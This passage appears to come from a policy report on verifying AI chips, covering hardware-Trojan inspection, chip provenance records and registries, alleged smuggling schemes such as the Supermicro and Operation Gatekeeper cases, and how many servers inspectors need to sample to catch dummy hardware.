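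More microscopes or faster settings would shorten the imaging. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists times from under a minute to almost 31 days for a 2.25-square-millimetre chip, depending on the detail and image quality. But an accelerator needs the slower settings because its features are much smaller than those of a 28-nanometre chip. Halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels, which would increase the imaging time from 3.4 years to nearly 14. Detecting a Trojan that changes only the wiring would also require pictures of the layers above.

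Inspectors could eventually use X-rays to examine a chip without destroying it. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes three-dimensional images with a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough for much of a modern chip's wiring. However, the researchers had cut the sample out of a chip, and it was less than 5 micrometres across. The institute has also imaged part of a 16-nanometre chip without cutting out a sample, at a coarser resolution of 18.9 nanometres. Both experiments used a particle accelerator as the X-ray source.

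Laboratory instruments are much slower. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports imaging about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours for the previous detector. If the circuit layers of the 800-square-millimetre die were 10 micrometres thick in total, imaging them at that rate would take about 7,600 years. The researchers believe two hours per scan would have been enough, which would reduce the total to about 1,500 years.

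Power measurements are quick on a chip of any size, but a Trojan's signal is harder to find on a larger chip. One of Tahghigh and Salmani's Trojans had 101 logic gates, which would be a tiny fraction of an accelerator's circuits. Averaging more recordings reduces random noise only by the square root of their number, so a signal 1,000 times weaker needs a million times as many recordings. A probe close to the right part of the die would pick up a stronger signal, but the inspector would need to know where to put it.

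### What a few destroyed chips show about the rest

Since the best inspection destroys the chip, a buyer has to judge the batch from samples. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends "cut-and-choose", in which an inspector destroys some of the chips and the buyer uses the others. If a fraction f of a large batch contains a Trojan and the inspection recognises it with probability d, the chance that n random samples reveal nothing is

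(1 − f × d)^n

A Trojan in the photomasks appears on every die printed with them, so a single sample is enough if the inspection is reliable. If a Trojan is in only 1% of the chips, ten samples would miss it about 90% of the time, even with a perfect inspection. A 95% chance of finding it would require 299 samples. Inspecting that many would destroy about $9 million of hardware if each chip cost $30,000.

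The formula also assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of finding the Trojan. If the Trojan consists of lookalike cells, the microscope will miss it in every sample, so 100 clean results are no better than one. The buyer has to pick the samples from the delivered batch, which L-3 Communications didn't do with its memory chips.

A clean sample represents only chips made with the same masks and process. A foundry could make a second set of masks, or someone could swap chips after they left the factory. To know which chips a destroyed sample represents, the inspector needs reliable records of how the foundry made each chip and who has handled it since.

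## How do records follow a chip from factory to owner?

A chip's record usually begins when the factory tests the wafer, writes an ECID into each die and stores the test results under that number. The chip gets other numbers later as companies package, mount and sell it. Each time, someone has to record that the old and new numbers belong to the same chip.

### One chip's trail

In an imaginary example, an AI processor's die comes from the eighth column and fifth row of wafer 12. The assembly company places the die in a package beside several memory dies, and the package gets a serial number. Another company mounts the package on a circuit board, and a server maker puts eight such boards into a server. The board and the server have serial numbers too, but the invoice to the first owner may list only the server's. Three years later, a reseller takes the server apart and advertises eight used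 GPUs.

Tracing a chip from factory to owner requires records of four links: die to package, package to board, board to server, and server to owner. If companies record each link correctly for 99% of chips, and errors in different links are independent, all four records are correct for about 96% of chips (0.99^4). Out of 100,000 chips, roughly 4,000 would have an error in at least one record.

The industry standard SEMI E142 covers the first step by linking manufacturing data to a die's position on the wafer and in the package. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* reports that assembly companies, which have thin profit margins, have been reluctant to adopt it. Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions, which sells software for this tracking, said some companies now lose business because they don't comply.

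A gap at this stage can let rejected chips back into trade. Nitza Basoco, a manager at the test-equipment maker Teradyne, recalled that customers of a previous employer had returned chips that had earlier failed testing. The company had to investigate in detail to find out that somebody had picked up the rejects and distributed them. A buyer able to look up the test results by ECID would have known at once that the chips had failed.

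Computer makers have better tools for the server stage. The Trusted Computing Group's *Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology* (2024) describes a scheme in which each company in the chain signs a certificate listing the hardware, and a root of trust ties that list to the machine. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a guide to checking the parts inside laptops and servers against information that vendors store in each device. Intel offers a tool that compares a machine with its signed factory record and shows any differences. After an authorised repair, the tool saves the changes in a "delta" file for Intel to sign, so a later inspector can tell a documented replacement from an unexplained one.

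The last link, from server to owner, is the weakest. A factory can make recording part of its production line, but a reseller has little reason to tell the maker who bought a used GPU.

### Four ways to keep the record

| Method | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paper certificates | Anyone who can contact the companies named | Easy to copy, and often cover a whole lot |
| Maker's lookup service | Anyone with the chip's number | Often stops at the finished chip |
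| Signed handovers | Anyone with the chip and the signers' public keys | An owner can sign one chip over to two buyers |
| Shared ledger | Every member, or the public | Preserves false entries along with true ones |

AMD runs two services based on a hardware bill of materials (HBOM), a list of a product's components and their origins. In the first, retrieval, a customer scans a barcode or enters the chip's serial number and receives a file that AMD has signed. The file includes the production lot, the wafer, the die's position on the wafer and the factory's location. It uses a draft version of SPDX, a common format for such lists, and follows a framework from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. In the second, endorsement, a buyer who already has an HBOM submits it, and AMD compares it with its own records and signatures.

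If a seller changes "wafer 12" to "wafer 13" in the file, the signature no longer matches. But a seller can copy a genuine chip's barcode onto a clone, and the lookup then returns an authentic file about a different chip. To catch this, the buyer has to read the number from the silicon or, better, make the chip sign a fresh challenge.

Even when an AMD file belongs to the right chip, it covers only the chip's manufacture, from the design hand-off to the finished silicon. AMD cites export violations as one reason provenance matters, but the fields it lists don't include an owner or a current location. An investigator could use the service to identify a seized chip, but not to discover that someone had diverted it.

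Customers also have to trust AMD's account of its own production. In a talk summarised in SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026), AMD's Prabhu Jayanna argued for independent audits so that provenance data would not depend only on the maker's claims.

Signed handovers can extend the record beyond the factory. *End-to-End Traceability of ICs in Component Supply Chain for Fighting Against Recycling* (Zhang and Guin, 2020) proposes a system in which each company signs the ECID when it passes the chip on. In a simple version, the foundry signs a statement that the chip now belongs to company B. When B sells the chip to C, B signs a similar statement that includes a hash of the first one. A buyer checks that every signature is valid, that each signer is the owner named in the previous statement, and that the last owner named is the company selling the chip.

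The buyer then has to check that the statements belong to the chip they received. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, Mike Borza of the chip-design software company Synopsys says buyers can check a chip's certificate and private key at each handover. Chips with only an ECID have no key to check, so a cloner could copy the number and present the genuine chip's history as the clone's.

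Signatures don't stop B from selling the same chip to both C and D on paper. Each buyer would see a valid chain. They would discover the fraud only by comparing records, which a shared ledger helps them do.

### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a ledger that several parties keep jointly and can only add to. *SPOQchain* (2024), a proposal for tracing products with blockchains and PUFs, explains that each new block of entries includes a hash of the block before it. Changing an old entry changes its block's hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next block. The other parties can see the mismatch because they hold their own copies. A blockchain can be open to the public or restricted to approved members.

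If B tries to sell the same chip twice, members can see the first sale in the ledger and reject the second. The ledger can also help with theft in transit. In *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024), the seller's entry transfers ownership only when the receiver confirms delivery. If a thief takes the chips from the lorry, the seller therefore remains the owner of record, and a buyer who checks the ledger would see that the thief has no right to sell them.

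A ledger cannot verify that a chip's first entry is true. If a broker registers a used, relabelled chip as new, or a foundry employee registers rejects as good chips, the false entry stays in the ledger with a date and a valid signature, and every later sale adds an accurate entry after it. The signature identifies who made the false claim, which helps a prosecutor but not the engineer who has already installed the chip. A ledger also cannot detect a missing entry. If a smuggler sells a chip for cash and records nothing, the ledger still lists the previous owner.

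Companies that already trust one maker could get much of the same protection from that maker's signed database. A blockchain is more useful when the members are competitors or in rival countries and won't accept any single company as the record keeper. Either design works only if the companies use it. Airehenbuwa, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Security with Digital Twins*, name the lack of a real-world system for tracing components back to their source as a significant limitation of the electronics supply chain.

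### Committing to a list without publishing it

nacicankaya proposes a simpler way to expose changes to old records, which TSMC could adopt alone. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, is the leading foundry for advanced AI chips. It would compute a short hash from its list of chip IDs and publish the hash while keeping the list private. If an employee later deleted some smuggled chips from the list, it would no longer produce the published hash.

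The worry about insiders has some basis. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of manufacturing secrets. But photographing a screen is much easier than altering a production database unnoticed, and the case is not evidence that anyone has altered one.

The proposed hash is the top of a structure called a Merkle tree. For four chips, with H as the hash function, TSMC would compute:

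a = H(ID 1), b = H(ID 2), c = H(ID 3), d = H(ID 4)

e = H(a, b), f = H(c, d)

root = H(e, f)

TSMC publishes only the root. To prove later that chip 3 was on the list, it gives an inspector d and e. The inspector reads ID 3 from the chip, computes c from it, combines c with d to get f, and combines e with f to get a root. If it matches the published root, chip 3 was on the list when TSMC published it. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a different ID that would pass this check.

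Proving that a chip belongs to a list of four takes two hashes, and each doubling of the list adds one more. A list of about a million chips (2^20) therefore takes 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes, about as much data as a 100-word paragraph. A list of a billion chips would take 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

TSMC would also have to mix a secret random number into each ID before hashing it, and reveal chip 3's number along with the proof. Otherwise the inspector could probably work out ID 4 by hashing likely candidates until one matched d, because neighbouring dies have almost identical ECIDs.

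A proof like this shows that one chip is on the list but not how many others are, and the proposal would let TSMC keep the size of each batch secret. To count the chips, inspectors would need the whole list, which they could check by recomputing the root. If TSMC lost its archive, no one could recover it from the root.

The commitment has the same weakness as a blockchain, because TSMC could leave chips off the list from the start. nacicankaya thinks this is far-fetched for chips that already exist, since someone would have had to plan the deception before governments cared about secret stocks of AI chips. That is a good reason to commit to the old records soon, but the argument is less convincing for future batches, because by then everyone will know what the list is for. Comparing the list with the foundry's purchases of blank wafers might expose a large omission.

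nacicankaya infers that the list exists because a 2013 industry standard defines the ECID and foundries need such numbers to investigate faults. The title says TSMC "most definitely" has the list, but in the text nacicankaya writes "in all likelihood" and cites no statement from the company. It is also an inference that TSMC gives every chip a unique ID and that it has kept the records for several years. AMD's service makes these two inferences more plausible, because TSMC manufactures many of AMD's processors and AMD can look up the wafer and die position of individual chips. However, the data could be in AMD's archive rather than TSMC's.

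### From production records to a registry

A production record is complete when the chip leaves the factory. A chip registry is a database of chip identities with their current owners and locations, so it has to be updated whenever a chip changes owner or location. If a GPU is seized, the production record can show that it is genuine and which wafer it came from, but only the registry can show that it was supposed to be in Singapore, for example.

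CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed that BIS run a registry of exported AI chips. Exporters would supply the data under a licence that BIS would normally approve, and owners would have to report when they resold, destroyed or lost a chip. CNAS thought a pilot, with some inspections to check the entries, could cost less than $1 million.

Other proposals would put a broader body in charge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a registry run by the United States and its allies, covering each chip from fabrication to destruction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have a new international technical body run the registry, perhaps without formal power over governments. BIS could act fastest, since it already licenses exports and can punish false statements. But a rival government would have little reason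 to trust a registry controlled by the US government. That distrust matters more for an international agreement than for export controls.

Two proposals in Congress would authorise the Commerce Department to keep such a record. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced, would let the department record each exported AI chip's location and current user, using data from companies that hold an export licence or other authorisation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June, would let officials demand data from more types of companies, including those that design, make, sell, distribute or guard the chips. It would exempt companies that only fabricate chips from its security-mechanism requirements, but whether they would still have to supply data is unclear. Its requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States,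 so a chip stolen there and then smuggled out might never have been recorded.

The first entries in a chip registry should be fairly easy to get right. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry to the accounting of nuclear material and notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below the 14-nanometre generation in 2023. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says a secret factory for untraced "ghost chips" near the state of the art would be very hard to build. After the sale, the registry's accuracy depends on a much larger number of owners and resellers.

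### How a registry goes wrong

If a chip is resold and neither the seller nor the buyer reports it, the registry stays wrong until an inspection. Requiring both to report would catch a dishonest party only if the other is honest.

Repairs create errors in the registry even when everyone is honest. CNAS estimated that about 5% of Nvidia A100s, then the most common controlled AI chip, fail each year in heavy use. The estimate is rough because it takes a 0.92% failure rate from the specification sheet and assumes that chips in busy data centres fail about five times as often. CNAS put the stock of exported controlled chips at about 1 million in 2023, which would mean 50,000 failures a year. If owners forgot to report one replacement in ten, the registry would gain 5,000 wrong entries a year. After two years it would have 10,000, which is the number of chips CNAS used as its threshold for large-scale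 smuggling. Maintenance contractors could reduce these errors by scanning the ECIDs of both chips during each swap.

An owner can disguise smuggling by reporting a working chip as broken and scrapped, then selling it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore recommends verified decommissioning, similar to the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials. An official or a trusted contractor would have to read the chip's ID and watch its destruction. A photograph of a smashed package would be weaker evidence, since the package might contain a different die.

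Buyers acquired some chips before any registry existed, which leaves a gap in the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the resale of H100s and inspecting data centres to check what they report. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers are getting better at training AI on a mixture of chip types, so someone could add old, unregistered chips to a registered cluster and exceed a legal limit without the regulator knowing. The gap should shrink as faster chips appear and old ones become less valuable.

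### Do traceability rules reduce counterfeits?

US defence procurement rules require contractors to trace electronic parts back to the original manufacturer or, if they can't, to take responsibility for inspecting and testing them. Daniel DiMase, who runs the company Aerocyonics, told Semiconductor Engineering that newer US and European measures point towards compulsory traceability. He cited the US CHIPS and Science Act, Europe's Cyber Resilience Act and Digital Product Passport, and Section 5949 of a US defence act, which restricts federal purchases of certain semiconductors.

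The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also begun to make exports easier in return for reporting. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with a US headquarters or parent can receive them without a licence if they meet certain reporting requirements. These reports could supply part of a registry.

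The IEEE 802.1AR standard complements SEMI E142 by specifying how a device can carry a certificate of its identity. Many large chip designers already trace their products, but their custom systems don't share data across the supply chain. SEMI has started an international project to align these systems. Its first task is to agree on what traceability should achieve, so a common system is probably years away.

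Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether traceability rules reduce counterfeiting. GIDEP received fewer reports after the defence rules tightened, but companies left so many of the counterfeits they found unreported that the drop is weak evidence. A better study would buy lots with and without a complete trail from similar sellers, test random samples from each, and compare the counterfeit rates. New records would do little to protect buyers of the obsolete parts that counterfeiters favour, because nobody can go back and record who handled them.

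## How do smugglers deceive inspectors, and what would expose them?

Smugglers of AI chips usually lie first about the buyer, and then about the hardware only if an inspector comes to look for it. A typical scheme needs a company in a country that can receive the chips, orders that appear to be for that company's own use, and a logistics firm willing to repack the servers and send them on to China or Hong Kong. The second shipment is a re-export, and it is illegal without a US licence even if the first needed none.

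### The route through a third country

In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, explains why the chip trade is easy to exploit. US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so American officers have few chances to intercept a shipment. The designers also rarely sell directly to the final user. A chip may first pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is another opportunity to divert it.

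The resellers are the hardest part of this chain to watch. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes only a few major distributors but many small resellers around the world. Under US rules, Nvidia or a server maker is responsible for what a reseller does with the chips only if it knew that the reseller meant to divert them. A seller that sees a red flag, such as an order that doesn't fit the customer's stated needs, must ask questions and can't protect itself by avoiding the answers. The rules also bind foreign resellers, but US investigators often can't see their records without the local government's help.

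Some of this trade can be traced in public records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group in Washington, searched Chinese government records, company filings and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, from companies without credentials.

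### How many chips get through?

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. She doesn't say who made the estimate or give its range. An earlier CNAS estimate for 2024 alone ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000. Spread evenly over two years, the estimate Tavenner cites comes to about 225,000 chips a year, which is above the CNAS median but within its range.

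Researchers at CNAS and at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, built their statistical models on the more than ten cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Together, these cases set a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. To estimate the total, the researchers also have to estimate what share of smuggling nobody has detected. Suppose the known schemes moved 60,000 chips. If half of all smuggling stays hidden, the total is 120,000, and if 90% stays hidden, it is 600,000. Feldgoise uses the same two percentages to explain why the estimates are so uncertain.

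A rough calculation from dollar values suggests that the high estimate of 450,000 chips is possible, but can't confirm it. The chips in the university contracts cost about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments that C4ADS found would contain roughly 450 chips, a thousandth of the estimate. But C4ADS counted only chips that the records named, and a careful smuggler would not name them. In one criminal case, prosecutors allege that a single Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of a diversion scheme. If an eight-GPU server cost $300,000, that would be about 8,300 servers containing 67,000 GPUs. If all of them went to China, this buyer would account for about 15% of the estimate.

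### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Supermicro, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment and stresses that all the claims in it are allegations.

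According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at the Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, what to order from Supermicro. Company-1 claimed to be the final user, and false documents supported the claim. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through its own facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers were diverted in about three weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025.

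The size of the orders attracted attention inside Supermicro. The company's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which is based on the text of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor, controlling who had access during audits, and helping produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for its purchases.

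The real servers were already in China, but Supermicro's auditors still expected to see them. The defendants therefore allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro servers. The auditors inspected one of the warehouses in August 2025. The defendants allegedly reused some of the dummies in December, when the US Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that Company-1's purchases were where the exporter had said they would be.

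Before that visit, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker unboxed the dummies and moved labels and serial-number stickers onto them and their boxes, using a hair dryer, presumably to soften the glue. They then repacked everything in Supermicro packaging. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald note that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

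An inspector who compared those stickers with the export papers could have found a perfect match. The numbers could have been genuine and the boxes Supermicro's own. The inspection would still have failed because someone can peel off a sticker and put it on something else.

### What Sun admitted and what remains to be tried

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, lists four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

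The plea settles Sun's guilt on those counts. It makes the general account of a smuggling conspiracy much more credible, but it does not prove every detail of the indictment or convict anyone else. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Supermicro's board. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. His lawyer had revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro, which might matter to the defence. Chang has not appeared in court.

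On 8 December 2026, prosecutors announced a new indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, as a defendant alongside Liaw and Chang, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly used his own companies as fronts to hide that the servers he ordered were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Prosecutors say one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. He is a fugitive, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

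Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants, but C4ADS had already drawn attention to it in September because of its Nvidia imports and its complicated mix of owners, who may have ties to China. It imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, though that total is not an estimate of smuggling.

Supermicro isn't a defendant either. The company maintains that the men deceived it, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. DIGITIMES's *美超微回應AI伺服器轉運案 強調早已禁止與Megaspeed交易* (2026) reports that after the December indictment, Supermicro said it had long since banned dealings with Megaspeed. Nvidia responded to the March charges by calling diversion "a losing proposition" because it gives diverted systems no service or support, as quoted by Singh, Freifeld and Nellis. The lack of support should make smuggled servers worth less, but if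 the allegations are true, buyers were still willing to pay for a great many.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Smugglers in a second US case also used labels, but to make genuine chips look like something else. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation run from Texas in which officers seized more than $50 million worth of Nvidia GPUs. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs. More than $50 million of the scheme's money came from China by wire transfer.

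Prosecutors have also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. The sworn statements filed with those charges give the most detailed account, though their claims are allegations. In *Criminal Complaint* (2025), BIS agent Christopher O'Neill says that buyers claimed the GPUs were for customers in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand. The GPUs went to American warehouses, where workers replaced the Nvidia labels with ones bearing the name "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented company. The export filings then described the GPUs as adapters or controllers. Some GPUs bought by a Houston company went on to China through Singapore and Malaysia.

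Gong allegedly hired the workers and called them "engineers" who would "test and inspect" the goods. One worker told agents he had relabelled boxes for Gong four or five times and got the warehouse addresses from an encrypted group chat with 20 to 30 members. The labels were always already there when he arrived. He said Gong never explained the purpose, but he had seen videos about the export ban and suspected that "it was not a good thing".

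Information from people, rather than a check on the chips, exposed the scheme. On 10 May 2025 agents learned of pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. They visited two days later with an undercover officer and saw people changing the labels. BIS detained the goods, and the intended recipients thought the undercover officer had stolen them. According to Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, one of the alleged conspirators offered $1 million to get the GPUs back but wanted someone to inspect them before paying. Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, allegedly helped find six people to inspect them.

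Yuan is also said to have stopped an employee from putting false labels on another batch, because he thought they would look suspicious. The employee removed the Nvidia labels and left the GPUs unlabeled. A false name does give customs officers something to investigate. "SANDKYAN" had no history as a chip maker, and anyone who opened a box of supposed adapters would have found large GPU boards. But customs officers open few boxes, and the delivery orders for the warehouse often gave only the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets.

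### What each inspection can prove

A check at export might have caught the Gatekeeper shipments. The Supermicro scheme was allegedly designed to deceive checks after arrival, and the available methods differ considerably in what they could have detected there.

| Check | What a good result shows | Main costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | The papers agree on the goods, buyer and route | Staff time, some of which software can save | Forged papers and later resale |
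| Site visit | Hardware that matches the list was there that day | Travel, trained inspectors and access to the site | Good replicas, and anything moved afterwards |
| Live video | Someone is showing matching hardware to a camera | Secure cameras or the time of local staff | Good replicas, synthetic video and a false location |
| Random return | The owner could produce a particular chip by the deadline | Shipping, spare chips and secure storage | Swapped labels, and chips that nobody has asked for |

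Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as the least effective of these methods. An auditor picks a random sample of chips and follows each through contracts, customs filings, bills of lading and the receiving warehouse's log. Such a check can catch a careless exporter or a US company that sells directly to a forbidden customer. It probably would not have caught Company-1, whose papers allegedly agreed with each other because the conspirators had written them together.

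Documents from third parties, such as electricity bills, are harder for smugglers to fake. Eight-GPU servers can each draw about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the 8,300 servers in the earlier estimate would need some 83 megawatts, plus cooling. A company that claimed to be running them should have electricity bills to match. If it claimed to be storing them, the inspector could ask why it was leaving such expensive hardware unused while newer models came out. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that a site that could not hold the declared number of chips is suspicious even if the inspector has no list of serial numbers.

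An inspector usually needs a list of the chips a company has now. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but these record only what the company has received over time. Data centres in BIS's programme for approved "validated end users" already have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend this duty to other buyers.

It also matters who inspects. According to Taiwanese prosecutors, an order for more than eight high-end AI servers requires company staff to visit the customer. *PBS's Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* describes a case whose defendants include Nvidia and Supermicro staff. If a salesperson is part of the scheme, a visit by the seller gives no protection. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit independent auditors, which it does not do now. This would give BIS more inspectors than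 its own budget allows, but an auditor chosen and paid by the exporter might still be "friendly".

#### Live video

Auditors can inspect a site by video instead of traveling to it. The inspected company can install fixed cameras, or its staff can carry one through the building while an auditor tells them where to go. The main weakness of video is that the company controls what is filmed and perhaps the signal too. AI can now generate convincing video in real time, so the auditor should make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a certain rack. Cameras that sign their footage make it harder to substitute a fake feed. If each fixed camera is in view of another, tampering with one will appear on the other's recording.

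These precautions show that the video is live, but not that the servers work. A replica that would fool a visitor would look at least as convincing on video. Avellar and Grunewald also propose having staff show the system's dashboards, but the owner controls the software that generates them. CSET is more sceptical about the method as a whole. It judged location checks by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that video fell short on security.

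Both methods draw on nuclear inspections, where the International Atomic Energy Agency uses sealed cameras to watch stored material. The agency's early focus on declared facilities was one reason it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1990s. Chip inspectors have a somewhat easier task, because they only have to notice that declared chips are missing from the site where they should be, without finding the hidden site.

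#### Asking for a chip back

Under a random return scheme, BIS would pick a serial number from a central registry. The owner would then have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Because BIS chooses the chip, the owner can't prepare a few good examples to show inspectors.

The disruption would probably be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year. That is about five chips a year, so the rate is uncertain, but it is less than a tenth of the 5% that CNAS assumed for busy data centres. If the lower rate holds elsewhere, a registry would have far fewer replacements to track. BIS could lend the owner a spare while the chip was away. The embassies would have more to do, because they would need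 secure storage and staff who can recognise a swapped label or a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

IAPS rates mail-in inspections as highly effective, while CSET lists them among the methods that are not secure enough. Much of the disagreement may be about how the embassy checks the chip. If it only reads the serial number, the method has the same weakness as the Commerce Department's visit. Swapping the label is useless if the embassy tests the chip itself to verify its identity. Even then, 48 hours is long enough for a smuggler to fly a chip in from a neighbouring country. But the buyer in China would have to take that very chip out of a working machine, hand it over at once and then do the same for the next request. That is hard to keep up at scale, so IAPS's rating seems closer to the truth for large diversions,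 provided that the embassy tests the chip.

### Why a working chip is better evidence than a label

Avellar and Grunewald propose reading serial numbers as a first screen and then confirming the result by attestation, in which the chip signs a fresh challenge with a secret key. On a site visit this could work as follows:

1. The inspector picks servers at random from the export records, before the company can suggest any.
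2. Staff switch on each chosen server and disconnect it from every network.
3. The inspector connects a trusted computer and sends each GPU a new random number.
4. The GPU signs its answer. The inspector checks the signature and the maker's certificates, then compares the chip's certified identity with the export record.

A dummy server fails at the third step because it has no GPU to respond. Smugglers can move a sticker with a hair dryer, but the key stays inside the chip. A server with cheap GPUs in place of the expensive ones would also fail, because their certificates would identify a different model. The method also prevents double counting. If a company moved the same 100 genuine servers between two warehouses, new stickers could make them look like 200, but the inspector would see the same keys twice.

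Disconnecting the server stops it from relaying the challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere. An inspector in the room can make sure the server is disconnected, while an auditor on a video call can't rule out a hidden connection. Checking whether the maker has revoked a certificate requires the internet, but the inspector can do that later from another computer.

The result depends on the manufacturer having a reliable record of which chip keys were in which export shipment. Without one, the inspector can confirm that a server contains genuine GPUs of the right model, but not that they are the ones the company bought. The attacks on processor keys also make the result less certain. Still, making thousands of dummies answer correctly would be much harder than putting stickers on them.

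A server that doesn't answer may be a fake or a real one that is broken, so the inspector can open it and look for the GPUs. Testing servers that are still in their boxes also requires a suitable power supply, which an ordinary warehouse may not have. In that case, staff could take a sample of the servers to a data centre while the inspector watched them the whole way.

### How many servers should an inspector test?

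Nobody could switch on 8,300 servers in an afternoon, so inspectors have to sample. As with chips destroyed in the search for hardware Trojans, the result depends on two probabilities. If f is the share of servers that are replicas and q the chance that an inspector recognises a replica when examining one, the chance that at least one of n independent checks exposes the fraud is

1 − (1 − fq)^n

Suppose that 10% of the servers are replicas. If the inspector recognises every replica, each check has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance of finding nothing in 29 checks is 0.9^29, or just under 5%, so checking 29 servers gives the inspector a 95% chance of finding at least one replica. If the inspector recognises only one replica in ten, each check has a 99% chance of finding nothing, and the inspector needs to check 299 servers for the same chance of detection.

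The table gives the number of checks needed for 95% detection.

| Share of replicas | q = 100% | q = 50% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 | 29 |
| 50% | 5 | 11 | 59 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

The top row most closely matches what prosecutors describe at Company-1's warehouse, where dummies had allegedly replaced the purchased servers. If inspectors had used a test that no dummy can pass, checking one server chosen at random would have been enough to expose the alleged swap.

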